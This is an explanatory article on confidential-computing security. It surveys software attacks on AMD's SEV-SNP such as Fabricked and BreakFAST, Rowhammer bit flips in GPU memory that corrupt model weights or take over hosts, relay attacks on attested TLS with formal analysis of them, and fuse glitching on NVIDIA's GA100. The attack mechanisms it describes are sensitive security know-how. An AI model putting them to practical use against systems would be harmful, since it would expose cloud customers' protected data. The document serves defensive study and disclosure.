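Confidential virtual machines are meant to stop a server's operator from getting into a protected machine using software alone. Intel and AMD therefore can't exclude such attacks from their security guarantees, as they do interposer attacks, which require someone to open the server. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five such software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. Other experiments, on GPU memory, need even less access, since an ordinary customer who can run programs on the GPU can carry them out.

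### The table that records who owns each page

Memory encryption hides the patient's record from the hypervisor, but it does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting the encrypted bytes or putting old ones back. AMD prevents this with a reverse map table, which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and what the owner may do with it. The hardware checks the table when a processor core or a device accesses memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to the hospital's virtual machine, the hardware blocks the write.

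The table is in main memory too, so some of its entries cover the pages that hold the table. Those entries stop the hypervisor from rewriting the table, but only after the Platform Security Processor (PSP) has filled them in. The PSP is a small Arm processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores and runs only firmware signed by AMD. It also measures each virtual machine at launch and signs the attestation reports, which makes it the root of trust for SEV-SNP.

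The PSP's writes to main memory cross the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects cores, memory controllers and devices. Routing rules send some addresses to memory and others to devices such as a graphics card. The right rules depend on the motherboard and what is plugged into it, so AMD lets the motherboard's start-up firmware (UEFI, the successor to the BIOS) write some of them. AMD does not treat UEFI as trusted. The operator can replace it, and SEV-SNP does not check its signature, so an attacker can set some of the routing rules that the PSP's writes depend on.

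### Fabricked: a table that nobody filled in

*FABRICKED* (2026) exploits this dependence. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde first replaced an unneeded module in a motherboard's firmware with a few lines of their own code to show BA and B0 on the board's two-digit diagnostic display. The codes appeared, the machine started, and SEV-SNP switched on as usual.

The PSP writes the routing rules for ordinary memory and protects them against changes. UEFI writes the rules for devices and later asks the PSP to lock them. Schlüter and colleagues discovered that the fabric compares the PSP's requests with the device rules first, even when the PSP is writing to ordinary memory. Requests for memory from the main cores do not behave this way. The attack goes as follows:

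1. The operator installs firmware that never asks for the lock.
2. Just before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor changes a device rule so that it covers the table's addresses and leads nowhere.
3. The PSP fills in the table, and the fabric discards every write.
4. The PSP reports success, and the hypervisor restores the original rule.

The table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there, including entries that let the hypervisor rewrite it. From this point the attack resembles DDRop, but doesn't need the $159 of parts. The PSP keeps an encrypted record of each virtual machine's settings, and only the table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting that record. Schlüter and colleagues overwrote the part with the debug flag until the flag came on, then had the PSP decrypt the virtual machine's memory. Over 1,006 runs, this took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average. One run took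 21 attempts, which would be unlikely if each attempt had an even chance of success, so a few failures may have had some other cause. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts.

They also forged launch measurements by overwriting the same record, and this worked every time.

Schlüter and colleagues trace the attack to two causes. The PSP did not check that UEFI had locked the routing rules, which is an error in AMD's firmware. The fabric also applied device rules to memory requests, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a hardware error or intended. They advised AMD to have the PSP check or set the lock, and then rebuild its own map of memory.

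They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD assigned it CVE-2025-54510. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives 26 November 2025 as the release date of fixed firmware for the EPYC 9005 series. The public disclosure came in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's bulletin also lists the lowest safe firmware version for each processor series. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a hospital can set its policy to refuse servers with older firmware.

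The tests used only one processor model, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. Intel's design also treats UEFI as untrusted, but Schlüter and colleagues could not examine it because Intel does not document how it checks the routing. They mention a Google review of TDX that considered malicious UEFI and found no weakness. AMD has published source code for the PSP's firmware, which helped the researchers understand the attack, so Intel's secrecy may partly explain the lack of an equivalent attack on its chips.

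### Mior, BreakFAST and Staleus

Mior, made public in November 2026, also leaves the table incomplete. It sends the PSP's writes to a device that the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked discards them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the researchers believe the PSP reads the values back to check them, and that a graphics card can store and return them. XCA's *Mior* (2026), on the ETH Zurich group's website for these attacks, reports that the PSP's checks pass while critical protections remain uninitialised.

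Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, according to The Hacker News. It worked even with AMD's ciphertext hiding enabled. The attacker needs to control the hypervisor, UEFI and a suitable device, which an AI server is likely to contain.

BreakFAST exploits the PSP's authority. Requests on the fabric carry a trust level from 0 (most trusted) to 7 (least trusted). The PSP has level 0 and the hypervisor has level 7, and some components inside the chip accept settings changes only from highly trusted sources. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that the hypervisor can move such a component's addresses to overlap with the memory of a virtual machine it controls. The hypervisor then requests a routine PSP service on that memory. The PSP performs an ordinary memory write, but the fabric delivers it to the component with the PSP's full authority.

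Giersfeld and colleagues used a confused deputy attack to switch off SEV-SNP's checks in the IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a device may read or write. A device under the hypervisor's control could then access a customer's virtual machine directly. The whole attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds.

XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that interferes with caches. A processor core often keeps the newest version of some data in its own cache, and main memory holds an older copy until the core writes the data back. When the PSP reads memory, the chip normally checks the caches for a newer version, but the hypervisor can change a setting that turns this check off for the PSP. The PSP then reads outdated contents, or a core's older cached copy later overwrites what the PSP wrote. The attacker uses this to forge the record that holds the debug flag and the measurement. This is another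 failure of freshness, but it requires no access to the memory bus.

### Fixing one flaw at a time

The earliest of the five attacks, *RMPocalypse* (2025), affects every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP. According to SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*, it exploits a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. The main cores could control parts of the table while the PSP was still setting it up.

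| Attack | What goes wrong | What the attacker controls | AMD generations | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Main cores change the table during set-up | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | CVE-2025-0033 |
| Fabricked | The PSP's writes to the table disappear | Hypervisor and UEFI | Zen 5 tested | CVE-2025-54510 |
| BreakFAST | The PSP's writes change the chip's settings | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 |
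| Staleus | The PSP works with outdated memory | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | CVE-2025-54509 |
| Mior | The PSP's writes to the table go to a device | Hypervisor, UEFI and a device | Zen 5 tested | Not given |

Giersfeld and colleagues argue that Fabricked and BreakFAST belong to one systemic class, in which untrusted software reconfigures the chip's internal network. Two later attacks, Staleus and Mior, belong to the same class. Giersfeld and colleagues offer separate fixes for BreakFAST's causes only as a stopgap and recommend strengthening the architecture itself. Mior supports their view. It calls itself unrelated to Fabricked, and the attack worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix. It again started from UEFI that left routing settings unlocked, so whatever AMD changed after Fabricked did not remove the operator's influence over where the PSP's writes go.

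The number of attacks looks worse for AMD than it is, though. The researchers reported Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus within about two months of each other in 2025, so AMD did not repair one and then overlook the next. A component that one group has studied for a year will also have more known faults than components nobody has studied. And AMD can repair these faults with firmware, which it cannot do for the memory encryption in existing chips.

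Still, Mior may not be the last such attack. Each fix has removed one way of misleading the PSP, but a lasting fix would probably have to keep everything the operator controls out of the path between the PSP and memory. Even a good fix reaches customers slowly. AMD dated its own firmware for Mior 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in December, after the attack was public. Server makers then have to issue their own updates, and cloud companies have to install them.

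### A processor that accepted forged updates

The five attacks cause AMD's signed code to work from false information, but they don't change the code. CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that Google's security researchers disclosed in February 2025, allowed an attacker to replace some of that code, called microcode. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that determines how it carries out more complicated machine instructions. AMD issues microcode patches, and the processor is supposed to load only those that AMD has signed.

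Each patch comes with a public key. The processor computes a short value from this key and compares it with a value fixed in the chip. AMD computed the short value with a function called AES-CMAC instead of a cryptographic hash, which would have been safe. AES-CMAC prevents forgery only while its own key stays secret, but several generations of AMD processors shared one AES-CMAC key, an example key that NIST had published.

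The researchers could therefore construct a different public key that produced the expected value, and sign any patch. Their demonstration patch made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. An operator with administrator rights could have used the flaw against a confidential virtual machine, whose encryption keys depend on good random numbers. AMD replaced the faulty check, and customers can confirm the repair from the version numbers in an attestation report.

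*SKYFALL*, published by ETH Zurich and Google in the same week as Mior, recovers data that a confidential virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The attack needs neither a forged patch nor a corrupted table, and it obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

### Rowhammer and the value of one bit

Rowhammer requires no control over the hypervisor or the firmware. DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that opens one row thousands of times between refreshes can change bits in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to write. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports minimums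 of 12,300 to 15,800 openings on the four NVIDIA cards tested.

IlSoftware.it's *GPU NVIDIA sotto attacco* points out that the attacker has to run their own code on the victim's GPU. Another customer who rents time on the same card could do this, but someone who only sends prompts to a model can't.

One wrong bit in a model's weights can matter a great deal. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

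2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

The weight 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary, and f = 0. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction gives about 0.5005, a negligible change. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. That one weight then dominates every sum it enters. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in this position, so nearly every weight in a typical model is vulnerable to the same flip. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format that many models use, the exponent has eight bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

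*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card. GPUs are harder to attack than CPUs because their memory responds up to four times more slowly and refreshes more often, which leaves less time for hammering. The attack produced only about two bit flips in each bank, a section of memory with its own set of rows. These were enough to cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* in Tom's Hardware.

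### From a damaged model to control of the host

Three attacks from April 2026, called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, targeted the GPU's page tables. If a flipped bit changes a page-table entry so that it points to a page containing other page-table entries, the attacker's program can edit those entries and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

An attack on the GPU can extend to the computer that houses it. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that GDDRHammer can also reach CPU memory and that the researchers suggest turning on the IOMMU as a defence. GDDRHammer and GeForge both worked with the IOMMU off, but Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took control of the system with it on.

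A customer who controls the host has roughly the same powers as the operator. A confidential virtual machine is meant to withstand an attacker with those powers, so a patient's record in its memory would not be exposed immediately. But BreakFAST and Staleus require only control of the hypervisor. On a server without the fixes, an attacker could in principle start with a rented share of a GPU and reach someone else's confidential virtual machine, though nobody has demonstrated the full attack.

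### GPUThor's hundreds of thousands of flips

Modern memory has a defence called target row refresh, which samples the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get round this by opening many decoy rows, so that the sample misses the real target. Earlier GPU attacks mostly opened the target and decoys equally often, about once in each refresh interval of up to 1.9 microseconds. At that rate, each row is opened around 16,800 times in 32 milliseconds, barely above the minimum needed to flip a bit, which probably explains why these attacks flipped so few bits.

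Repeated requests to open the target row did not help at first, because the GPU merges requests for the same row into one. Lin and colleagues worked out which requests the GPU merges and how to avoid it. They also found that the defence seems to act only about once every 72 refresh intervals. They concentrated on the target between those moments and reached an average of 6.6 openings per interval, or about 110,000 in 32 milliseconds.

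| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte with error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

Lin and colleagues projected the GPUThor rates from four banks on each card, hammering each bank for 24 hours. They report up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but this compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. When they ran both attacks on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* reports that the time needed to find a useful flip fell from 21.9 hours to about 1.1 minutes.

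### Why error correction can miscorrect

TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC) after GPUHammer. ECC stores extra bits with the data, and the type in these cards corrects one wrong bit and detects two.

A very wasteful error-correcting code stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

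- One flip gives 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, and the hardware restores it.
- Two flips give 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns. The hardware knows that something is wrong but not what the data was.
- Three flips give 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the hardware "corrects" the last bit and returns the wrong answer without a warning.

Real codes are much more compact, but their valid patterns are all at least four flips apart, so three flips can leave the data only one flip away from a different valid pattern. The hardware cannot distinguish this from a single error. Such codes suit accidental errors, which rarely affect three bits so close together, but an attacker can keep hammering the same small area.

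With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 places across the four cards where two bits flipped close enough together to defeat correction, and two places where three bits did. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples. These counts assume that the code protects each 16 bytes with one extra byte, which is an outside guess because the design is undocumented. The guess can't be quite right, because a code that corrects one error and detects two over 16 bytes needs nine extra bits, one more than a byte holds. The counts would change somewhat with a different layout.

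The test with ECC on does not depend on that guess. The researchers ran it only on the A6000, because the cloud company that supplied the other cards did not let them enable ECC. The A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped all work on the GPU until a reset. A card can also report itself as defective after nine errors in one bank or 512 overall.

Lin and colleagues also took control of the host with ECC on. They observed triple flips that the hardware miscorrected. They found that even double flips were useful, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double error, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. They showed full control with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* credits the attack with it on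 all four cards.

### Data-centre GPUs and NVIDIA's response

All four cards are Ampere-generation workstation models with GDDR6 memory, and none of them offers CC mode. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on which Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate any bit flips. Their one test on a GPU with HBM, an A30 with the older HBM2, showed that it merges memory requests in the same way as the other cards. This removes one possible obstacle for an attacker but doesn't show that bits in the memory can be flipped.

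They argue that the attack remains feasible on the A100, which also uses a code that corrects one error and detects two. According to TecnoAndroid, they think newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memory, which corrects errors inside the memory chips, might also be vulnerable if an attacker can flip several bits together, though this is only an argument so far. In the spring, before GPUThor, HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* had described the newer GDDR7 cards as apparently safe.

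The hospital would find it hard to notice a successful attack on an H100, because neither the GPU's firewall nor its attestation would reveal a changed memory cell. ECC is therefore the main safeguard. The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the traffic to its memory, and if it uses a mode like AES-XTS, a single bit flip would scramble a 16-byte block, or eight 16-bit weights. The attacker could not choose the new values but could still damage the model.

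Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, now together with isolation measures. ECC makes the attack slower and easier to notice, but Sims estimates that it also slows the GPU by roughly 10%. Renting whole GPUs is a more dependable precaution for a hospital, because no other customer's program then runs on the same memory.

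## Formal analysis of attestation and firmware

Attack experiments find one fault at a time, and a system that withstands them may still have faults they missed. Formal analysis can sometimes rule out a whole class of faults. An analyst describes a protocol or program in a mathematical language, along with what the attacker can do and what must never happen. Software then searches for a violation or proves that none exists.

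In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors applied this method to the connection between a client and a TEE. They showed that a client can verify a genuine machine and still encrypt its data to an attacker.

### How a protocol becomes a search problem

Sardar's group used ProVerif, a tool for analysing security protocols. It assumes that encryption is perfect, so only someone with the right key can read an encrypted message. The attacker can read, block, alter and replay any message on the network. The analyst can also give the attacker a particular secret to see which security guarantees then fail. ProVerif translates the protocol and the attacker's abilities into logical rules and works out what the attacker could learn over any number of connections. It may produce a proof, an attack listed as a series of messages, or no answer.

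In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested whether an attestation report belongs to the connection in which it arrives. This requires that if a client accepts a report on a connection with secret x, and the TEE issued it on a connection with secret y, then x equals y. If the hospital accepts a report on a connection whose secret is 50, but the TEE issued it on one whose secret is 80, then there are two connections with somebody between them.

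### The handshake and the relay

TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. Version 1.3 starts with a handshake:

1. The hospital sends a random number (a nonce) and its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. The server replies with its own half. Both sides compute the shared secret and use it to encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends a certificate containing a public key, a signature over the conversation so far, and a closing message.
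4. The hospital checks these and sends its own closing message. Both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the patient's record from the shared secret and the conversation up to the server's closing message.

Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which the intra-handshake version sends inside the certificate in step 3. The TEE can put any value in one field of the report, and the hospital checks this value to tie the report to the connection.

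Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a weakness that doesn't depend on that value. Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a draft internet standard replaced the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which identifies a server's hardware and software but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the hospital's connection to another genuine machine running the same program, perhaps one the attacker owns and can open.

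In a relay attack, the attacker's machine doesn't need to be genuine. It passes the hospital's nonce to a real TEE, receives a valid report containing that nonce, and presents the report as its own. The hospital then completes the key exchange with the attacker.

### Seven values that did not stop it

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested four candidate values for the free field and three combinations of them. The early exporter in the table is a value that both sides compute from the client's first message.

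| Value in the report | Where it was used | How the relay gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's system, as first analysed | The attacker forwards the nonce |
| Separate attestation nonce | No system named | The attacker forwards the nonce |
| Early exporter | No system named | The attacker forwards the first message unchanged |
| Server's public key | No system named | The attacker has the matching private key |
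| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named | The attacker forwards both |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium demonstration, Meta's updated specification | The attacker forwards the nonce and has the private key |
| All three of the above | An earlier draft standard | The attacker forwards the first message and has the private key |

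When the report includes the public key, the attacker needs the private key that the TEE uses to sign the handshake. The attacker sends their own Diffie-Hellman half to the hospital, signs the handshake with the stolen key and attaches the genuine report. Every check passes, and the attacker knows the shared secret because they helped to create it.

A nonce alone fails against anyone who controls the network, while bindings that include a public key fail only after the key has leaked. *TLS and TEEs*, the reply from Cocos AI's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, acknowledges the attack but stresses that the key must leak first. Cocos AI creates a new key pair for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract the key during a single handshake. Someone able to do that could probably also read the patient's record from the TEE's memory.

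Sardar and his co-authors answer that private keys can leak in other ways. The operator may supply the key from outside the TEE, or a software bug may expose it. An attacker may also target a different machine whose secrets are easier to extract. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine with the expected software and firmware. An attacker who had extracted secrets from one TEE machine in their possession and was able to intercept the network traffic could therefore impersonate the service. The equipment used in TEE.fail makes this a practical concern.

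The timing of intra-handshake attestation limits any repair. The group defines binding to the shared secret as level 1, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake as level 2, and to the keys that encrypt application data, such as the record, as level 3. None of the seven values reached level 1. Level 3 seems out of reach during the handshake because the application data keys depend on messages that come after the report. The group's proposed repair, which changes the server's signature, reaches level 2.

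### Replies from the companies

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the response in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. CVE-2026-33697 appeared in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It covers Cocos AI, and its title includes the condition that the attacker has extracted a TLS key.

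Cocos AI later changed its protocol, and Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the new design achieves level 2. The Consortium's demonstration code was archived in July, and one vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day. Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable in September.

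Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an earlier fault, in which attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could therefore reuse its report and TLS keys indefinitely. The audit caught this fault but missed the relay, and according to Miladinovic and colleagues, the auditors did not use formal methods.

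The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes reports that cover both the public key and the client's nonce. Meta also records the identities of authorised host machines in an outside log. This could make it harder for an attacker to use a report from their own machine, but the binding still fails if the private key leaks.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list 14 published vulnerability entries and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The list overstates the problem because three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw under different identifiers, and several others cover one fault in different Privasys packages. The severity comparison is also misleading. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD excluded physical attacks, but it can supply the stolen key that many relay attacks need.

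### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers prefer to attest after an ordinary TLS handshake has finished. Usama and Tiru (2026) describe a design in which the client requests a second certificate and signature over the established connection, with the attestation evidence attached. By then both sides have the final keys, so the evidence can depend on them. A report from the attacker's connection to the TEE would not match the hospital's connection. The hospital must hold back the patient's record until this check succeeds.

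In the talk abstract *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar notes that formal analysis of this proposal is still under way. Sardar co-wrote the proposal, so has a stake in the choice between the two approaches. That choice is up to SEAT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, by late October 2026 the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, and the competing protocols were still individual proposals.

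Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues for attesting the TEE first, giving it a secret, and then using that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this approach. The approach doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the secret must reach the TEE safely. If the sender encrypts the secret with a public key from the attestation report, a leak of the matching private key exposes the secret too.

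*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called TLSLatch, along with a proof. An observer program inside the confidential virtual machine identifies the server's public Diffie-Hellman value and has the hardware sign a report containing that value's hash. The client checks the hash against the value it received and sends no protected data until they match. An attacker can copy the public value but cannot compute the shared secret without the private number behind it.

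The proof concerns an attacker who has stolen the server's ordinary certificate key. For a random secret of ℓ bits, the chance that the client accepts the connection, sends the secret and the attacker recovers it is at most

2^(−ℓ) + a negligible amount

The first term is the chance of guessing the secret. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a report, that TLS encryption is secure, and that the client performs its checks correctly. It also assumes that the observer approves only halves created inside the TEE, and that their private numbers stay there. The written proof depends heavily on these last two conditions, but it doesn't verify the code that has to meet them.

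Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that a binding needs a shared secret to stop relays, but TLSLatch uses only a public value. Both results may hold because they concern different properties. The ProVerif analysis requires both ends to have the same secret, while the TLSLatch proof requires only that the attacker cannot read the request.

### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

A hospital that receives separate reports from a CPU and a GPU has a similar problem. Both reports may be genuine but come from different computers, as in the borrowed GPU attestations described earlier. A sound design has to establish that the virtual machine in the CPU's report shares its encryption keys with the GPU in the other report.

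When Meta's virtual machine starts, it runs NVIDIA's usual attestation check on the GPU, accepts only the firmware versions that Meta uses, and shuts down if a check fails. The CPU's report includes a measurement of the software that makes these checks, so it provides indirect evidence that the GPU passed them.

The user's phone attests that GPU indirectly. The phone attests an orchestrator, which attests the machine running the model, which has already attested its GPU. Each step relies on measured software working correctly. The chain prevents genuine software from accepting a GPU with the wrong firmware, but a forged CPU report still defeats it.

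Another design could put a hash of the GPU's report and the key exchange with that GPU into the free field of the CPU's report. The hospital could then check the connection itself. This design would also fail if the attacker could forge the CPU's signature. Neither Sardar's models nor the TLSLatch proof includes a GPU, so they leave this connection unproved.

### Proofs and reviews of firmware

A protocol proof assumes that the TEE isolates its programs. The TEE relies on a monitor for much of this isolation. The monitor is a small trusted program that manages confidential virtual machines and keeps the hypervisor out of them. Arm's confidential computing design, CCA, uses a Realm Management Monitor, and Intel's equivalent is the TDX module.

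Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, verified an early version of Arm's monitor with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They showed that the code follows a simpler specification, and that this specification protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines. The proof covers C and assembly code, and it holds when several processor cores run the monitor at once. Such cases are hard to test because a fault may appear only when two cores act in a particular order.

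*A Verification Methodology for the Arm Confidential Computing Architecture* (Fox, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) describes how Arm's engineers used theorem proving for the monitor's specification, model checking for a prototype's code, and tests for errors involving several cores. Model checking checks code against all permitted inputs, usually within limits such as a maximum number of loop repetitions. The engineers did this work while Arm was still developing the monitor, so they could correct errors before products depended on it.

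The best-known examinations of TDX are expert reviews rather than proofs. Google's researchers spent nine months reviewing the first version with access to Intel's source code. Their 2023 report lists 81 possible lines of attack and 10 confirmed security problems, one of which let an attacker run code in a highly privileged processor mode. Intel fixed the problems before the general release of the processors.

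Google and Intel reported five more vulnerabilities in TDX 1.5 in February 2026. The most serious let a hostile host make a virtual machine debuggable while importing it from another server, which exposed its decrypted memory. The reviews led to fixes for real faults, but the second also shows why a review cannot guarantee that none remain, especially after the maker adds features.

Engineers can apply similar methods to circuits. OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip, uses property checking on some of its hardware blocks. An engineer might write the rule "once software locks this register, its value stays the same until reset", and a tool then looks for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. Property checking works best on small blocks, such as the one that manages interrupts. A circuit with 100 one-bit storage cells has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, so larger blocks may be too complex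 to check fully. The tool also checks only the rules that engineers have written.

### Where a proof stops

A proof holds only for its model, so an attacker can exploit anything the model leaves out. The relay analysis assumes that the attacker has a stolen TLS key but, as Van Lare points out, it also assumes that the hardware root of trust is sound. Attesting after the handshake would therefore not stop someone who had extracted Intel's attestation key.

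Proofs about programs normally assume that memory returns the last value written. Even if a proof correctly showed that the TDX module always fills a new page table with empty entries, the DDRop interposer could still discard those writes. An analyst could include this attacker in the model, but the proof would then fail on current chips.

The software may also differ from the written protocol. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its verifier could accept AMD reports in which the free field was empty or missing. A proof of the protocol would have assumed that the verifier compared that field with the expected value.

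Chips can also differ from their specifications. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which some forms of an instruction for generating random numbers could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. A program that created keys from those values could follow a proven protocol exactly and still produce a key that an attacker could guess.

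## Physical examination of chips

Attestation would not reveal a defective or altered circuit, and the circuit that signs the report could itself be altered. Somebody has to examine a finished chip to learn whether it matches its design and protects the secrets stored in it. The most thorough methods destroy the chip, so the hospital can learn about the chip that handles its records only from other chips of the same design.

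### Fuses and device keys

A factory prints every chip of a given design from the same set of masks, so the chips start out alike. Each chip then gets its own identity from its fuses, tiny elements that can change state only once. An ordinary fuse changes when a current breaks a connection, and an antifuse changes when a voltage punctures a thin layer of insulation and creates one.

Fuses hold the secret behind the device key, along with many settings. A maker can use them to switch off parts that failed testing and sell the chip as a cheaper model. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that NVIDIA's GA100, the die inside the A100, has 16,384 fuses. The fuses control sections of memory, groups of processing cores, the PCIe and NVLink connections and the video circuits.

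A fuse keeps its state with the power off, so someone who opens the chip may be able to see the secret stored in it. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues recovered bits stored in the antifuses of 40-nanometre chips. This showed that makers were wrong to sell antifuses, as they long have, as a high-security memory in which secrets are especially hard to see. The researchers used passive voltage contrast, in which a beam of ions charges the exposed circuit. A punctured antifuse provides an electrical path to the rest of the chip, so structures connected through it lose the charge and look different from isolated ones.

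### Ways into a finished chip

| Method | What it can do | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope imaging | Show the layout of the circuits | No |
| Passive voltage contrast | Show some stored bits and some hidden connections | No |
| Optical probing | Show values as they move through a running chip | Usually |
| Voltage glitching | Make a running chip commit an error | Usually |

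The back of the chip is the easier side to attack. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that most high-performance chips sit face down in their package, with the transistors against the package and bare silicon on top. Near-infrared light passes through silicon. Once the lid is off and the bare silicon has been ground thinner, an attacker can use that light to watch transistors switch, or use a laser to disrupt them. Some makers add protective meshes, but these are in the metal layers on the other side, so an attack from the back avoids them.

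An attacker can use voltage glitching without opening the chip. The attacker briefly disturbs the power supply while the chip is doing something important, such as checking whether to allow an operation. If the timing is right, the check goes wrong and the chip allows the operation.

### Writing locked fuses on NVIDIA's GA100

In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate used this technique on the CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA introduced in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. It has the same die as the A100, with most of the memory and many of the cores switched off. Kate disturbed the power supply during start-up until the fuse controller accepted writes it should have refused. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for this around an $8 microcontroller.

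Burning more fuses then turned features back on. Of ten cards, nine reached the full 80 gigabytes of memory and one reached 64. The unlocked cards had 120 to 126 groups of cores enabled, compared with 108 on a retail A100, and ran about 1.2 times as fast as the A100 in one benchmark. Tom's Hardware reports that the best card had the full feature set, but TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that error correction was untested and NVLink did not fully work.

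Kate blames the fuse design as well as the glitch. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so in a safe design, burning more fuses can only add restrictions to the chip. On the GA100, burning some fuses relaxes restrictions. A second researcher independently found the same flaw, which makes the result more credible. Kate reported it to NVIDIA, which has not commented publicly and can do little about cards already sold.

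Being able to write a fuse does not imply being able to read one, and neither account mentions a stolen key. Overwriting the secret would not directly help an attacker, because NVIDIA certified the key made from the original secret, and a changed secret would produce an uncertified key.

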